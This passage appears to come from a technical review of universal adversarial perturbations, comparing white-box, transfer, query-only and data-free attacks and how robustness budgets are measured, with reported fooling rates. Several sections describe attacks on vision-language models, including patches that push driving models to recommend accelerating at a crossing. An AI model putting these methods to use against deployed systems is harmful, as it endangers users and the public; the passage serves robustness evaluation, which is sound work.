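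The cap only approximates the attacker's goal of changing the label. A model can mislabel an image while p is still 0.4, and the search then keeps working on an image that is already mislabeled. With many labels, p can also be just under 0.2 and still be the highest probability. Hayes and Danezis use a loss that compares the model's original label with the most likely other label, so an image stops contributing exactly when its label changes.

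Shafahi and colleagues proposed a cap at about the same time as Mummadi and colleagues but set it much higher. Their value of 9 corresponds to p ≈ 0.0001, so it affects only extreme cases. Their attack on the network Inception-V3 was still more successful with this cap than without one. Mummadi and colleagues did not cap the loss in targeted attacks, where the attacker minimises the loss for the chosen label. That loss cannot fall below zero, so even complete success on one image can't make up for failures on the others.

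An evaluator who leaves out the cap may find only weak patterns and conclude that the model is robust. White-box access makes a strong attack possible, but the attacker still has to choose a suitable objective.

### Why evaluators give the attacker the weights

The main argument for assuming white-box access is that it covers all weaker attackers. An attacker with the weights can do anything an outsider can. If no pattern within the budget makes the model fail, no attacker can find one, whatever they know. NIST gives worst-case testing as the main reason to analyse white-box attacks, but acknowledges that the assumptions are very strong.

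Secrecy is also hard to guarantee. Some developers publish their weights, and an intruder or employee can copy private ones. NIST describes model extraction, in which an attacker works out information about a model by querying it. A leak is especially useful to an attacker making a universal perturbation, who needs the weights only while making the pattern.

The best possible attack with full knowledge of the model may be stronger than the one an evaluator ran. Some defences make gradients uninformative without making the model much harder to fool. Gradient ascent then fails, but a perturbation made on a different model may succeed. A claim of white-box robustness is therefore more convincing if the evaluator has also tried methods that don't use the target's gradients.

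One objection to defending against an attacker with full knowledge of the model is that the defence may lower accuracy more than the deployment's actual risk justifies. According to NIST, adversarial training and randomised smoothing, two of the most promising defences, tend to lower accuracy. Every user then gets a less accurate model, even if nobody with the weights ever attacks it. NIST also describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping and blurring rather than optimisation.

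The objection is strongest where the weights are well protected and mistakes do little harm. Its strength also depends on how much less effective an attack is without the weights, which researchers can measure.

### Patterns made on another model

An attacker without the target's weights can use the gradient methods above to make a pattern on a surrogate, a model whose weights they do have, and then try it on the target. Some attackers train the surrogate on the target's answers. Others use one or more existing models and never query the target while making the pattern.

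In the original ImageNet experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made one pattern for each of six networks and tested it on all of them, with a budget of 10. The fooling rates were:

| Network the pattern was for | Same network | Best other network | Worst other network | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 71.8% | 42.1% | 50.4% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 74.0% | 39.9% | 49.9% |
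| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 46.2% | 39.2% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.5% | 53.6% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 50.5% | 45.5% | 47.1% |

On average, a pattern fooled its own network on 84% of images and another network on 52%. Keeping the weights secret would therefore have helped, but the networks would still have changed their answers on about half the images. The patterns transferred best between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. Success on a pattern's own network was a poor predictor of success on others. The VGG-F pattern was the strongest on its own network but transferred less well than the VGG-16 pattern.

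Hayes and Danezis ran a similar test with three CIFAR-10 networks. On ResNet-101, a pattern made on VGG-19 gave an error rate of 61.2%, while one made on ResNet-101 itself gave 85.1%, so not having ResNet-101's weights lowered the error rate by about 24 percentage points. They describe the drop as just 5.4%, but they are comparing 61.2% with the VGG-19 pattern's 66.6% error rate on VGG-19, and the two networks differ in vulnerability. They also trained a generator against all three networks together. On two of the networks, its patterns worked almost as well as patterns made for that network alone, but on VGG-19 the error rate fell from 66.6% to 49.9%.

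Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations transfer worse than per-input ones of the same size, although universal perturbations are often said to transfer well. They made both kinds on a ResNet-18, aiming each perturbation at a chosen label, and tested them on a VGG-16 and on a second ResNet-18 that differed from the first only in its random starting weights. To make the comparison fair, they counted only images that the perturbation had made the first network mislabel. The per-input perturbations produced the chosen label more often on both other networks, for all ten classes.

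This fits Park and colleagues' finding that networks learn much less about real images from universal perturbations than from per-input ones (23.2% accuracy against 74.5%). If perturbations transfer because different networks rely on the same subtle statistical cues, a pattern with fewer of those cues should transfer less. The shortage doesn't seem to come from having to cover very different pictures, since accuracy rose only to 23.9% when they made patterns for images of a single class, and only to 27.1% for a narrower subclass.

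Park and colleagues counted a transfer as successful only when the second network gave the chosen label, whereas any change of label counts in the ImageNet table. A pattern can therefore look highly transferable by one measure and much less so by the other. For an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, knowing the target's weights seems to help more when the perturbation has to be universal.

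*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the common practice of using one undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate can overestimate transferability. Transfer also occurs outside images. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) reports that patterns made on one network-intrusion detector also worked against detectors with other architectures.

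### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can query the target may be able to do without a surrogate. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient of an objective F by trying random directions uᵢ:

g ≈ (1/2Nσ) Σ [ F(v + σuᵢ) − F(v − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

For each of N random directions, the attacker adds a small change to the pattern, then subtracts it, and sees which version works better. This gives a crude estimate of the gradient. With 20 directions in 150,528 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(20/150,528), or 0.01, where 1 would be perfect alignment. The search therefore relies on accumulating many small gains.

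Reducing the number of dimensions helps. *You Only Query Once* (2021), which makes universal perturbations from queries alone, does this by tiling. For example, a pattern that repeats a tile of 28 by 28 pixels has only 2,352 free values, and the cosine rises to about 0.09.

Many target models return only a label. With a single image, the label gives the attacker little guidance because most small changes don't affect it. A universal attacker can count the wrong labels across a batch, which gives a more gradual measure of progress. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) builds patterns using only the top labels. Yu, Jeon and Hwang (2023), in *Decision-BADGE*, estimate which way to adjust the pattern by randomly changing all pixel values at once. They report higher success than some attacks that tailor the change to each image or see the model's scores.

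Evolutionary search doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, kept a population of 50 patterns, combined and randomly altered the better ones, and repeated this for 64 generations. They used only GoogLeNet in the search and then tested the result on two other networks:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
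|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 58.2% |

Gradient ascent by Shafahi and colleagues had reduced accuracy on GoogLeNet, also known as Inception-V1, to 19.8%, but the two attacks had different size limits. Wang and colleagues limited the pattern's overall size rather than its largest change. Their mean squared change was below 50, compared with 100 for a pattern that moves every value by 10, but individual values could move by more than 10.

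It is also unclear how much the evolutionary search tailored the noise to the network. In the illustrated run, the misclassification rate was already 51.6% in the first generation, when the patterns were random, and reached only 54.7% in the last. The search mainly made the noise smaller while keeping its effect. This may be why the pattern worked even better on ResNet-50 than on the network used to make it.

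Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, combined gradient-free search with transfer. They studied three driving models that take camera images and describe in words what the car should do. Their attacker can query such models but doesn't know which one a passing car uses. In a driving simulator, they put a printed patch on a bus shelter beside a pedestrian crossing and tried to make each model recommend accelerating. They optimised each patch with the random-direction method above, using 20 directions in each of 150 rounds, or about 6,000 queries. The success rates, as shares of video frames, were:

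| Patch made for | On Dolphins | On OmniDrive | On LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| All three together | 64.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% |

At the crossing, patches succeeded on an average of 77% of frames against the model they were made for and 65% against a different one. Success rates in a motorway scene were slightly higher. Fernandez and colleagues measure transfer by dividing a patch's success rate on the new model by its rate on the model it was made for, and they report an average ratio of 0.815 at the crossing. Their formula gives 1.01 for the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive, rather than the reported 0.85, and correcting this entry raises the average to 0.84.

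So using different models in different cars would have given little protection against these patches. The experiment was small, with five runs per pairing and 8 to 12 frames per run, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. It also doesn't show how much knowing the weights would have helped the attacker, because even the patches made for the right model were made using only queries. The results provide little evidence about faint patterns spread over a whole image, because the patches could have any colours within their area.

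Optimising one patch against all three models brought no clear benefit. On each model, the shared patch did slightly worse than the better of the patches made for the other two models. An attacker who didn't know which model a car used would have done at least as well here by making a patch for LeapVAD alone.

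## How many samples the attacker needs, and from where

Mummadi and colleagues assume that the attacker has samples from the same distribution as the future inputs, but they don't specify how many. The attacker fits a pattern to these images and needs it to work on others, so finding the pattern is a learning problem, much like training a classifier.

### Success on the sample and on new images

Let F(v) be the fooling rate of a pattern v over the whole distribution, and F_N(v) its fooling rate on the attacker's N images. The attacker picks the pattern v̂ that does best on the sample. Testing v̂ on held-out inputs, which come from the same distribution but played no part in the search, gives an estimate of F(v̂). The generalisation gap is

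F_N(v̂) − F(v̂)

It is usually positive, because v̂ exploits accidental features of the N images as well as features that most images share.

A paper that reports only F_N(v̂) describes an attacker who knows the inputs, which is the earlier group attacker with s = N. In the earlier example of four numbers on a line, an attacker who sees 16 random inputs can choose a shift that causes errors on 59.8% of them on average, but the same shift causes errors on only 50% of new inputs.

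If the search always finds the best pattern for the sample, the two rates bracket the true vulnerability on average:

E[ F(v̂) ] ≤ max F(v) ≤ E[ F_N(v̂) ]

The first inequality holds because no pattern can beat the best one over the whole distribution. The second holds for the same reason that a group attacker always does at least as well as a universal one. A small gap therefore means that more data would hardly help, although the upper bound is only a guide because real searches are imperfect.

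The original algorithm's stopping rule depends only on the sample, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the fooling rate on both the sample and the validation images. They used a sample of 10,000 training images, ten per class on average, and an l-infinity budget of 10. The largest gap across six networks was 1.9 percentage points, on GoogLeNet, where the pattern fooled 80.8% of the sample and 78.9% of the validation images. On CaffeNet the validation rate was slightly higher than the sample rate. These gaps are small for a pattern with about 15 times as many adjustable values as the sample had images.

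Later authors have sometimes confused the two rates. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) compares its own validation rates with figures for the original method that mostly come from that method's fitting sample. Confusing the rates makes little difference when the fitting sample has 10,000 images. The paper also lists three of the original method's figures under the wrong network. For VGG-19, for example, it gives GoogLeNet's 80.8% instead of the correct 77.8%.

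With a few dozen images it could change everything. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Router*, attacked multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. They put a coloured frame six pixels wide around each picture to make the model output text of their choosing, with a different text for each kind of picture. Their results for the model LLaVA were:

| Images used to make the frame | Success on those images | Success on new images |
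|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 100% | 53% |
| 30 | 93% | 58% |
| 40 | 93% | 83% |
| 50 | 96% | 95% |

The middle column alone is not enough to conclude that ten images are plenty. The figures in the right-hand column are imprecise because the test set was small. For another model, Qwen2.5-VL, success on new images fell from 85% with 10 images to 63% with 20, then recovered. The sample sizes also don't apply to faint patterns that only have to cause some wrong label. In this attack, the frame could have any colours, and only exact matches to the chosen text counted as successes.

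### How far 500 images go

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of validation images using 500 training images, fewer than one per class. So an attacker doesn't need an example of every class, though the success rate rose when they used more images.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, tried to get more out of small samples. Ordinary ascent on the average loss fits the pattern to one set of weights and one set of images, so the pattern can exploit quirks of both. Their method, DM-UAP, makes the fitting harder on purpose. For each mini-batch of 125 images, it does the following:

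1. It adjusts a copy of the model's weights, in ten small steps, to lower the loss on the clean images.
2. It adjusts the images, also in ten steps, to lower the adjusted model's loss further.
3. It updates the pattern to raise the adjusted model's loss on the adjusted images.
4. It discards the adjusted weights and images and starts the next mini-batch from the originals.

The permitted adjustments grow over 20 passes through the sample, so the attacker develops the pattern on the easy cases first. The attacker then applies the finished pattern to ordinary images to attack the original model.

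The experiments covered five ImageNet networks, with a perturbation budget of 10 units on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. With 10,000 training images, DM-UAP had an average white-box fooling rate of 95.92% on the validation set. SGA, the best earlier method in this comparison, reached 94.98% by combining gradients from many small batches. The original method averaged 82.46% according to its inventors' published rates, but 69.4% when Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran it themselves.

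DM-UAP's lead over SGA is thus less than one point when data are plentiful. The differences are much larger with 500 images. These white-box averages come from the detailed results for each network (for SGA, the paper gives two slightly different rates on GoogLeNet, hence 94.5% here):

| Method | 500 images | 10,000 images | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 27.1% | 69.4% | 42.3 |
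| Average-loss ascent | 60.4% | 91.7% | 31.3 |
| SGA | 77.9% | 94.5% | 16.6 |
| AT-UAP (adjusts the images but not the weights) | 86.6% | 94.7% | 8.1 |
| DM-UAP | 92.3% | 95.9% | 3.6 |

An attacker using DM-UAP with 500 images does slightly better than one using plain average-loss ascent with 10,000. The number of samples an attacker needs therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

With 500 images, DM-UAP beats the state of the art by an average of 12.108 points, according to the paper's abstract. This average combines white-box and transfer attacks, though the abstract doesn't say so. Zhang, Xu and colleagues made a pattern on each of the five networks and tested it on all five, which gives 5 white-box results and 20 transfer results. The average over all 25 was 65.95% for DM-UAP and 53.85% for SGA. The white-box average was 92.29% for DM-UAP and 77.91% for SGA, a gain of 14.4 points, and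 the transfer averages were 59.37% and 47.83%, a gain of 11.5 points.

DM-UAP outperforms SGA in both settings, but two details make its advantage less impressive. More than half of the white-box gain comes from ResNet-152, which DM-UAP fooled on 83.9% of images and SGA on 43.0%. With 500 images, AT-UAP was also a stronger rival than SGA, and DM-UAP's gain over it is 9.7 points overall and 5.7 in the white-box setting.

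It is also unclear how much of the weaker methods' decline is due to overfitting. With 125 images per batch and 20 passes, a sample of 10,000 images allows 1,600 updates to the pattern, while a sample of 500 allows only 80. If the settings stayed the same for the small sample, some searches may have ended too early. Average-loss ascent on ResNet-152 reached only 18.9% with 500 images. High success on the sample itself would point to overfitting and low success to an unfinished search, but the comparison includes only validation rates.

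Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that the benefit of extra images levels off for every method they tried. An evaluator who wants a worst-case attack usually has plenty of data, and the only drawback of using a large sample is the extra computing time.

### From fresh samples to a few dozen images

The ImageNet attacks described so far used images from the target networks' training sets. A network tends to be more confident about those images, so they might not represent the images it will see later. The validation images in the original experiments were new to both the attacker and the network, so the small gaps there suggest that this matters little. Images the network has not trained on, such as the validation images in Mummadi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack, should work about as well for the attacker.

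Some attacks need far fewer images because they don't aim at labels at all. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the pattern that most disturbs one of the network's early layers. For a small pattern v, the layer's output on image x changes by about J(x)·v, where J(x) is the matrix of slopes of the layer's outputs with respect to the pixel values. They maximised

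Σ ‖J(xⱼ)·v‖_q^q, subject to ‖v‖_∞ = 10

where the sum runs over the attacker's images, and a larger q gives more weight to the outputs that change most. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked matrices. To find it, they repeatedly multiplied a trial pattern by the matrices and their transposes and rescaled the result.

With 64 images, this method fooled VGG-19 on 60% of validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. A better choice of q raised the rate on VGG-19 to about 63%. Even 16 images were enough for 56%. In Khrulkov and Oseledets's tests, the original method reached roughly 20% with 128 images. They add that it needs about 3,000 images to reach 60%, but they take this figure from a graph for GoogLeNet, so it isn't directly comparable.

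The method probably needs so few images because early layers detect edges and other simple features in much the same way in every photograph. Relying on early layers also limits the attack, because disturbing them changes the label only indirectly. Adding images barely raised the fooling rate above 63%, while DM-UAP reached 96.6% on VGG-19 with 500 images. The pattern that disturbs an early layer most isn't always the best attack. For example, the pattern made for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, more than VGG-16's own pattern did.

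### The wrong images, or none

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, tested an attacker whose images come from a different data set than the target network's. They used the original method to compute patterns from Places-205, a data set of scenes such as rooms and landscapes, and applied them to ImageNet networks. The fooling rate was 73.1% on CaffeNet and 28.2% on GoogLeNet, compared with 93.3% and 78.9% in the original paper. They concluded that such patterns depend strongly on the target data.

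That conclusion is too broad, since Zhang, Benz and colleagues' targeted patterns for GoogLeNet worked equally well when made from unrelated photographs. The different objectives may explain this. The original method moves on from an image as soon as its label changes, and a network is often unsure about unfamiliar pictures, so a small perturbation may be enough to change the label. Zhang, Benz and colleagues instead kept raising the target class's score. Part of the drop on GoogLeNet may also come from the implementation, since Zhang, Xu and colleagues got only 55.0% on that network using the original method with 10,000 ImageNet images.

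Mopuri and Garg also introduced the first attack that fits the pattern without any images. They fed the pattern alone to the network and adjusted it to minimise

−log( ā₁(v) · ā₂(v) · … · ā_K(v) )

where āᵢ(v) is the average activation in convolutional layer i. A pattern that strongly excites every layer should also swamp the features of any image it is added to. With a budget of 10, it fooled VGG-F on 81.6% of validation images, CaffeNet on 80.9%, GoogLeNet on 56.4%, VGG-16 on 47.1% and VGG-19 on 43.6%.

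Later methods closed most of the gap with attacks that use real data by finding better substitutes for images. Mopuri and colleagues gave their method, GD-UAP, random noise with the same average and range of values as real photographs, which raised its average fooling rate across six networks from 57.6% to 69.2%. Using real training images raised it to 81.3%. Random patterns of the same size fooled the networks on about 10% of images.

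*Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) instead used the model to synthesise a stand-in image for each class, then trained a perturbation generator on these images. Its average fooling rate was about 20 points higher than that of Fast Feature Fool. An attacker who has the model's weights therefore already has something like a sample of its training data.

The pattern can serve as a source of images too. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, noticed that a network assigns different labels to different regions of a half-finished pattern. Their method, PSP-UAP, adds noise to the current pattern, crops and enlarges random regions, and uses these crops in place of real images. It gives more weight to the crops that are hardest to disturb. Its white-box fooling rate averaged 89.95% over five networks, compared with 95.93% for SGA with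 real images, so having no images lowered the rate by about six points.

These white-box results for GoogLeNet all use a budget of 10:

| Images used to fit the pattern | Method | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 training images | DM-UAP | 93.3% |
| 500 training images | DM-UAP | 88.1% |
| 10,000 training images | Original method | 78.9% |
| 10,000 photographs of scenes | Original method | 28.2% |
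| None | PSP-UAP | 81.4% |
| None, noise in the right range | GD-UAP | 71.4% |
| None | Fast Feature Fool | 56.4% |
| None, noise in the right range | Original method | 10.6% |

The best method without images does better than the original method with 10,000 images. The result in the last row is no better than that of a random pattern, which fooled GoogLeNet on 10.3% of images. If evaluators tried only the original method, they could easily conclude that an attacker without data is harmless.

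However, these "data-free" attacks still relied on some images. Mopuri and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from another data set to decide when to stop the search, and Lee and colleagues chose their settings using ImageNet's training images. An attacker with no images would have to guess these settings and might do somewhat worse.

### When the future inputs drift

In the specification, "the same distribution" means that the attacker's samples and the future inputs are random draws from one source. But real inputs change over time. For example, a translucent sticker may stay on a camera lens for months while the weather, light and streets in view vary.

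If only some of the inputs change, the effect on the attack is limited. Suppose that a share λ of inputs is of a new kind and the rest are as before. The fooling rate then changes from F to

(1 − λ)·F + λ·F_new

where F_new is the rate on the new kind. A pattern with a 90% fooling rate will still fool between 81% and 91% of inputs if a tenth of them are new. But if a new camera sensor alters every image slightly, λ is 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. The attacker then has to test the pattern on the new images.

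Drift can also change which data are most useful to an attacker. The targets are images the model receives in use, and these may differ from its training images. If they do, a few hundred recent frames from the deployed model's camera may be more useful than the entire training set.

Held-out test inputs often differ very little from the inputs used to make the perturbation. In one experiment, Li and colleagues cut driving videos into sequences of ten similar frames, made the perturbation from half of each sequence and tested it on the other half. Even so, the success rate against the model InternVL3 fell from 100% on the frames used to make the perturbation to 61% on the others. The rate could well be lower on frames from a different journey.

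Developers may respond to drift by retraining the model, so the weights change along with the inputs. Mopuri and Garg tested something similar. They made patterns on networks trained on ImageNet, then tested them with Places-205 images on networks of the same or nearly the same design trained on Places-205. The original method's fooling rates fell by 19 to 30 points, while those of Fast Feature Fool, which is data-free, fell by 4 to 19. They cite this as a reason to consider data-free patterns the more serious threat, but those patterns started from much lower rates. On VGG-16, a 4-point fall from Fast Feature Fool's 47.1% leaves about 43%, while a 19-point fall from the original method's published 78.3% leaves about 59%.

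### What a defender gains by keeping training data private

Hospitals rarely publish patient images, which might protect medical classifiers from attacks that need samples. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) tested this in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, using classifiers for skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Developers commonly build such classifiers by taking a network trained on ImageNet and training it further on medical images. The attackers in this study had the finished weights and 100,000 everyday photographs but no medical images.

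Perturbations made without the medical training images fooled the skin classifier on about 80% of images and the X-ray classifier on about 50% when their norm was 4% of the average image's. On retinal scans, a norm of 8% gave a success rate of 40% to 60%. Perturbations made from the real training images worked better in each case, so keeping those images secret gave some protection.

The attack on the X-ray classifier worked much better when the pattern was made from real X-rays. That classifier has only two labels, "normal" and "pneumonia". The patterns made from everyday photographs pushed nearly every X-ray into "normal", which can't fool the classifier on much more than half of a balanced test set. The pattern made from real X-rays caused the classifier to mislabel almost every image. It swapped the two labels, which no fixed pattern can do to a linear classifier.

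Having real medical images mattered much less when the attacker wanted one particular diagnosis. In most cases, patterns made from everyday photographs produced the chosen label on more than 90% of images, about as often as patterns made from medical images. There were exceptions, such as one network on which the patterns aimed at "melanoma" produced that label on only about 10% of images, no more often than random noise did.

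Minagi and colleagues suspected that patterns made from everyday photographs worked because of the shared starting point, since a network changes fairly little when it continues training on medical images. For comparison, they trained new classifiers from random weights. The patterns worked less well on these but still had some effect. For retinal scans and X-rays, the new classifiers were about as accurate as the old ones but needed six times as many passes through the training data. Keeping the training data private may therefore protect a classifier better if the developer also avoids public starting weights.

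Keeping data private should protect a model more when its weights are private too, because an attacker then needs data to train a surrogate. A public model trained on similar data removes much of this protection. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, patterns that PSP-UAP made on one ImageNet network without real images fooled the other four on 70% of images on average, compared with 64% for SGA's patterns, which used real images. PSP-UAP also rotated, rescaled and shuffled its stand-in images to improve transfer, so the comparison doesn't show that real images are a disadvantage. Every surrogate was trained on ImageNet, as the targets were, so the attacker still benefited from the data without having any of the images.

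## The l-infinity budget: a fixed limit or the smallest perturbation that works

Without a limit on the perturbation's size, an attacker could paint over every picture. Most papers set this limit in advance as a maximum l-infinity norm. Mummadi and colleagues set no limit and assume only that the attacker wants the norm to be as small as possible. The two approaches produce different measures of robustness, which can rank two models differently.

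### What "every pixel may change" permits

With a budget of ε, the attacker may choose any pattern from the set

S(ε) = [−ε, ε]ⁿ

where n is the number of pixel values. Mathematicians call this set the l-infinity ball, although it has the shape of a cube. Each value can move by up to ε in either direction, whatever the other values do. With ε = 10, the attacker can raise the red value of one pixel by 10, lower its green value by 10 and leave the next pixel alone, but can't turn a white pixel black. The result must also be a valid image, so a value of 250 can rise by only 5.

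The limit bounds each change without restricting how many pixels change, as *Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out. A Euclidean (l2) limit instead lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few places, and a patch limit restricts only the area. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Change | Values changed | Largest change | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 10 | 150,528 | 10 | 3,880 |
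| Every value by 5.15 | 150,528 | 5.15 | 1,998 |
| 20 pixels from black to white | 60 | 255 | 1,975 |
| A 22 × 22 patch from black to white | 1,452 | 255 | 9,717 |

An l-infinity limit of 10 allows only the first two changes, while a Euclidean limit of 2,000 allows the second and third. The patch has by far the largest Euclidean norm, yet it leaves 99% of the picture unchanged.

The same l-infinity budget limits the attacker to a smaller Euclidean norm on a smaller image. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so changing each by 10 produces a Euclidean norm of 554.

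The choice of norm can reverse a comparison between models, so a robustness claim covers only the norm used to measure it. With an l-infinity limit of 10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled CaffeNet on 93.3% of validation images and VGG-16 on 78.3%. With a Euclidean limit of 2,000, the rates were 85.6% for CaffeNet and 90.3% for VGG-16. The same problem occurs with per-input attacks on defended models. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models under four norms. The top model under l-infinity, which its developers had trained against l-infinity attacks, ranked in the bottom half under each of the other three norms.

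### Two readings of the same curve

Let ρ_uni(ε) be the universal risk at budget ε, measured as a misclassification rate. It can't fall as ε rises, because every perturbation allowed under a smaller budget is also allowed under a larger one.

A fixed-budget specification picks ε and reports ρ_uni(ε), or the corresponding fooling rate. A minimal-norm specification picks a target rate δ and reports the smallest budget that reaches it:

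ε_uni(δ) = min { ε : ρ_uni(ε) ≥ δ }

Mummadi and colleagues call this quantity universal robustness, and a higher value means a more robust model. Their printed formula is slightly wrong because it minimises the risk ρ_uni instead of the budget ε. The printed and corrected formulas give the same answer if the curve rises steadily. But if the curve is flat just above δ, every budget on the flat stretch has the same risk, so the printed formula doesn't determine which one to report. They also write that a pattern with a norm below ε_uni(δ) reaches the target. "Below" should be "at most", since by definition no smaller pattern can reach it.

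The two specifications can rank models differently when their curves cross. Here are invented misclassification rates for two models under the worst universal pattern:

| Budget ε | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% |
| 4 | 15% | 35% |
| 8 | 30% | 48% |
| 10 | 45% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 62% |
| 16 | 92% | 75% |

At a fixed budget of 10, A is more robust, with 45% of images mislabelled against 55% for B. At a target of δ = 0.75, B is more robust, because the attacker needs a budget of 16 for B and only 12 for A. The rankings differ because they compare the curves at different points. A fixed budget of 16 would also favour B, and a target of δ = 0.4 would also favour A. If one curve lay above the other everywhere, the ranking would be the same for every choice of ε or δ.

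Measured error curves do cross as ε grows, at least for per-input attacks. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared four defended CIFAR-10 networks. The network with ordinary adversarial training had the lowest error at ε = 1 (38%) and the highest at ε = 8 (92%). Another network's error rose only from 43% to 73%. Scionis and colleagues found that all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the l-infinity ranking as ε varied, although they observed only one pair that swapped places only at budgets above the usual one.

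There is less evidence for universal attacks. Mummadi and colleagues checked their minimal-norm results on CIFAR-10 by attacking the same models with the older algorithm at a fixed budget of 20, and the defences ranked in broadly the same order. Since they changed both the attack and the specification, the check addresses the objection that the ranking depends on either one, but it involves only one network design.

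The simplest remedy is to publish the whole curve of success against ε. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends this because success depends heavily on the ε chosen. The curve would also reveal a defence that works only up to a particular budget. Risse and colleagues saw the slope of two models' curves change near the budget used in training, which could mean that training had moved the decision boundary only just past that point. Of the 22 conference papers they reviewed, 12 gave results for a single budget.

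### Measuring ε_uni by repeated halving

Gradient methods can't search for the smallest successful pattern directly. *AttackBench* (2024), which compares per-input attacks, gives the reason: the condition that a label be wrong is not differentiable. It is either met or not, and so provides no slope to follow. Mummadi and colleagues get around this by running a series of fixed-budget attacks:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 255.
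2. Set ε to the midpoint and run the average-loss attack with that budget.
3. If the pattern reaches the target misclassification rate, keep the lower half of the interval. Otherwise keep the upper half.
4. Repeat until there have been ten attacks, then report the smallest pattern that reached the target.

In a search that ends near 14.9, the figure for the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeds at budgets of 127.5, 63.75, 31.88 and 15.94. It then fails at 7.97, 11.95 and 13.95, succeeds at 14.94, and fails at 14.44 and 14.69. The remaining interval is 255/1,024 wide, or about 0.25, so smaller differences between reported scores are not meaningful.

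The attack's success at 14.94 proves that a pattern of that size works on the test images, but its failure at 14.69 doesn't prove that no pattern of that size would. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true ε_uni, and a stronger attack could lower it but not raise it. Mummadi and colleagues acknowledge this, though they write ε_uni(0.95) ≤ 19.92 for their street-scene network and use an equals sign for the CIFAR-10 figure. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, whether by giving too high an ε_uni or, in a fixed-budget test, too low a misclassification rate.

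The gap can matter in practice. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) re-examined 12 robust models with a per-input attack whose loss function, optimiser and step sizes could be adjusted, and found smaller successful perturbations than before. The ImageNet figure of 8.4 for Mummadi and colleagues' undefended network came from attacks of only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, though each step used far more images. Methods published years later, such as DM-UAP, might well lower that figure.

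Better attacks can only lower a defence's score, so evaluators can sometimes stop early. Scionis and colleagues describe comparing a new defence, attacked lightly, with an established one, attacked thoroughly. The evaluator can stop if the new defence already looks worse at every budget, but has to keep attacking it if it looks better.

When the search works by halving, one unlucky failure sends it into the upper half of the interval, and it never returns to the budgets below. This may explain some odd jumps in the scores that Mummadi and colleagues report for defended networks. In one case, the score rose from 55.78 to 93.27 and then fell to 63.75 as the training budget increased in equal steps. Repeating each failed attack from several random starting patterns would make such failures rarer.

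The bound is also less certain for future images than for the test set. The CIFAR-10 evaluation used 512 test images. If a pattern mislabels exactly 75% of them, its rate over the whole distribution could easily be four percentage points higher or lower, so a pattern that barely meets the target on the test images might miss it on new ones.

### Errors that the attacker gets for free

The risk ρ_uni(0) is the model's ordinary error rate, so every curve starts there. The ImageNet network has 77.57% accuracy, so its curve starts at 22.43%. If the images it already misclassifies stay misclassified, an attacker aiming for δ = 0.75 has to cause errors on another 52.57% of all images, which is 68% of those the network gets right. For the CIFAR-10 network, which has 93.25% accuracy, the corresponding share is 73%.

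This makes the two networks' scores of 8.4 and 14.9 hard to compare, even apart from the difference in image size. A model with 25% accuracy has ε_uni(0.75) = 0, because its ordinary errors already reach the 75% target. That is reasonable for a user who cares only about how often the answer is wrong, but a researcher who wants to know how much damage a pattern does would do better to set the target as a share of correctly classified images. For the ImageNet network, causing errors on 75% of those images corresponds to δ = 0.81, again assuming that images already wrong stay wrong.

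### Where 10 out of 255 came from

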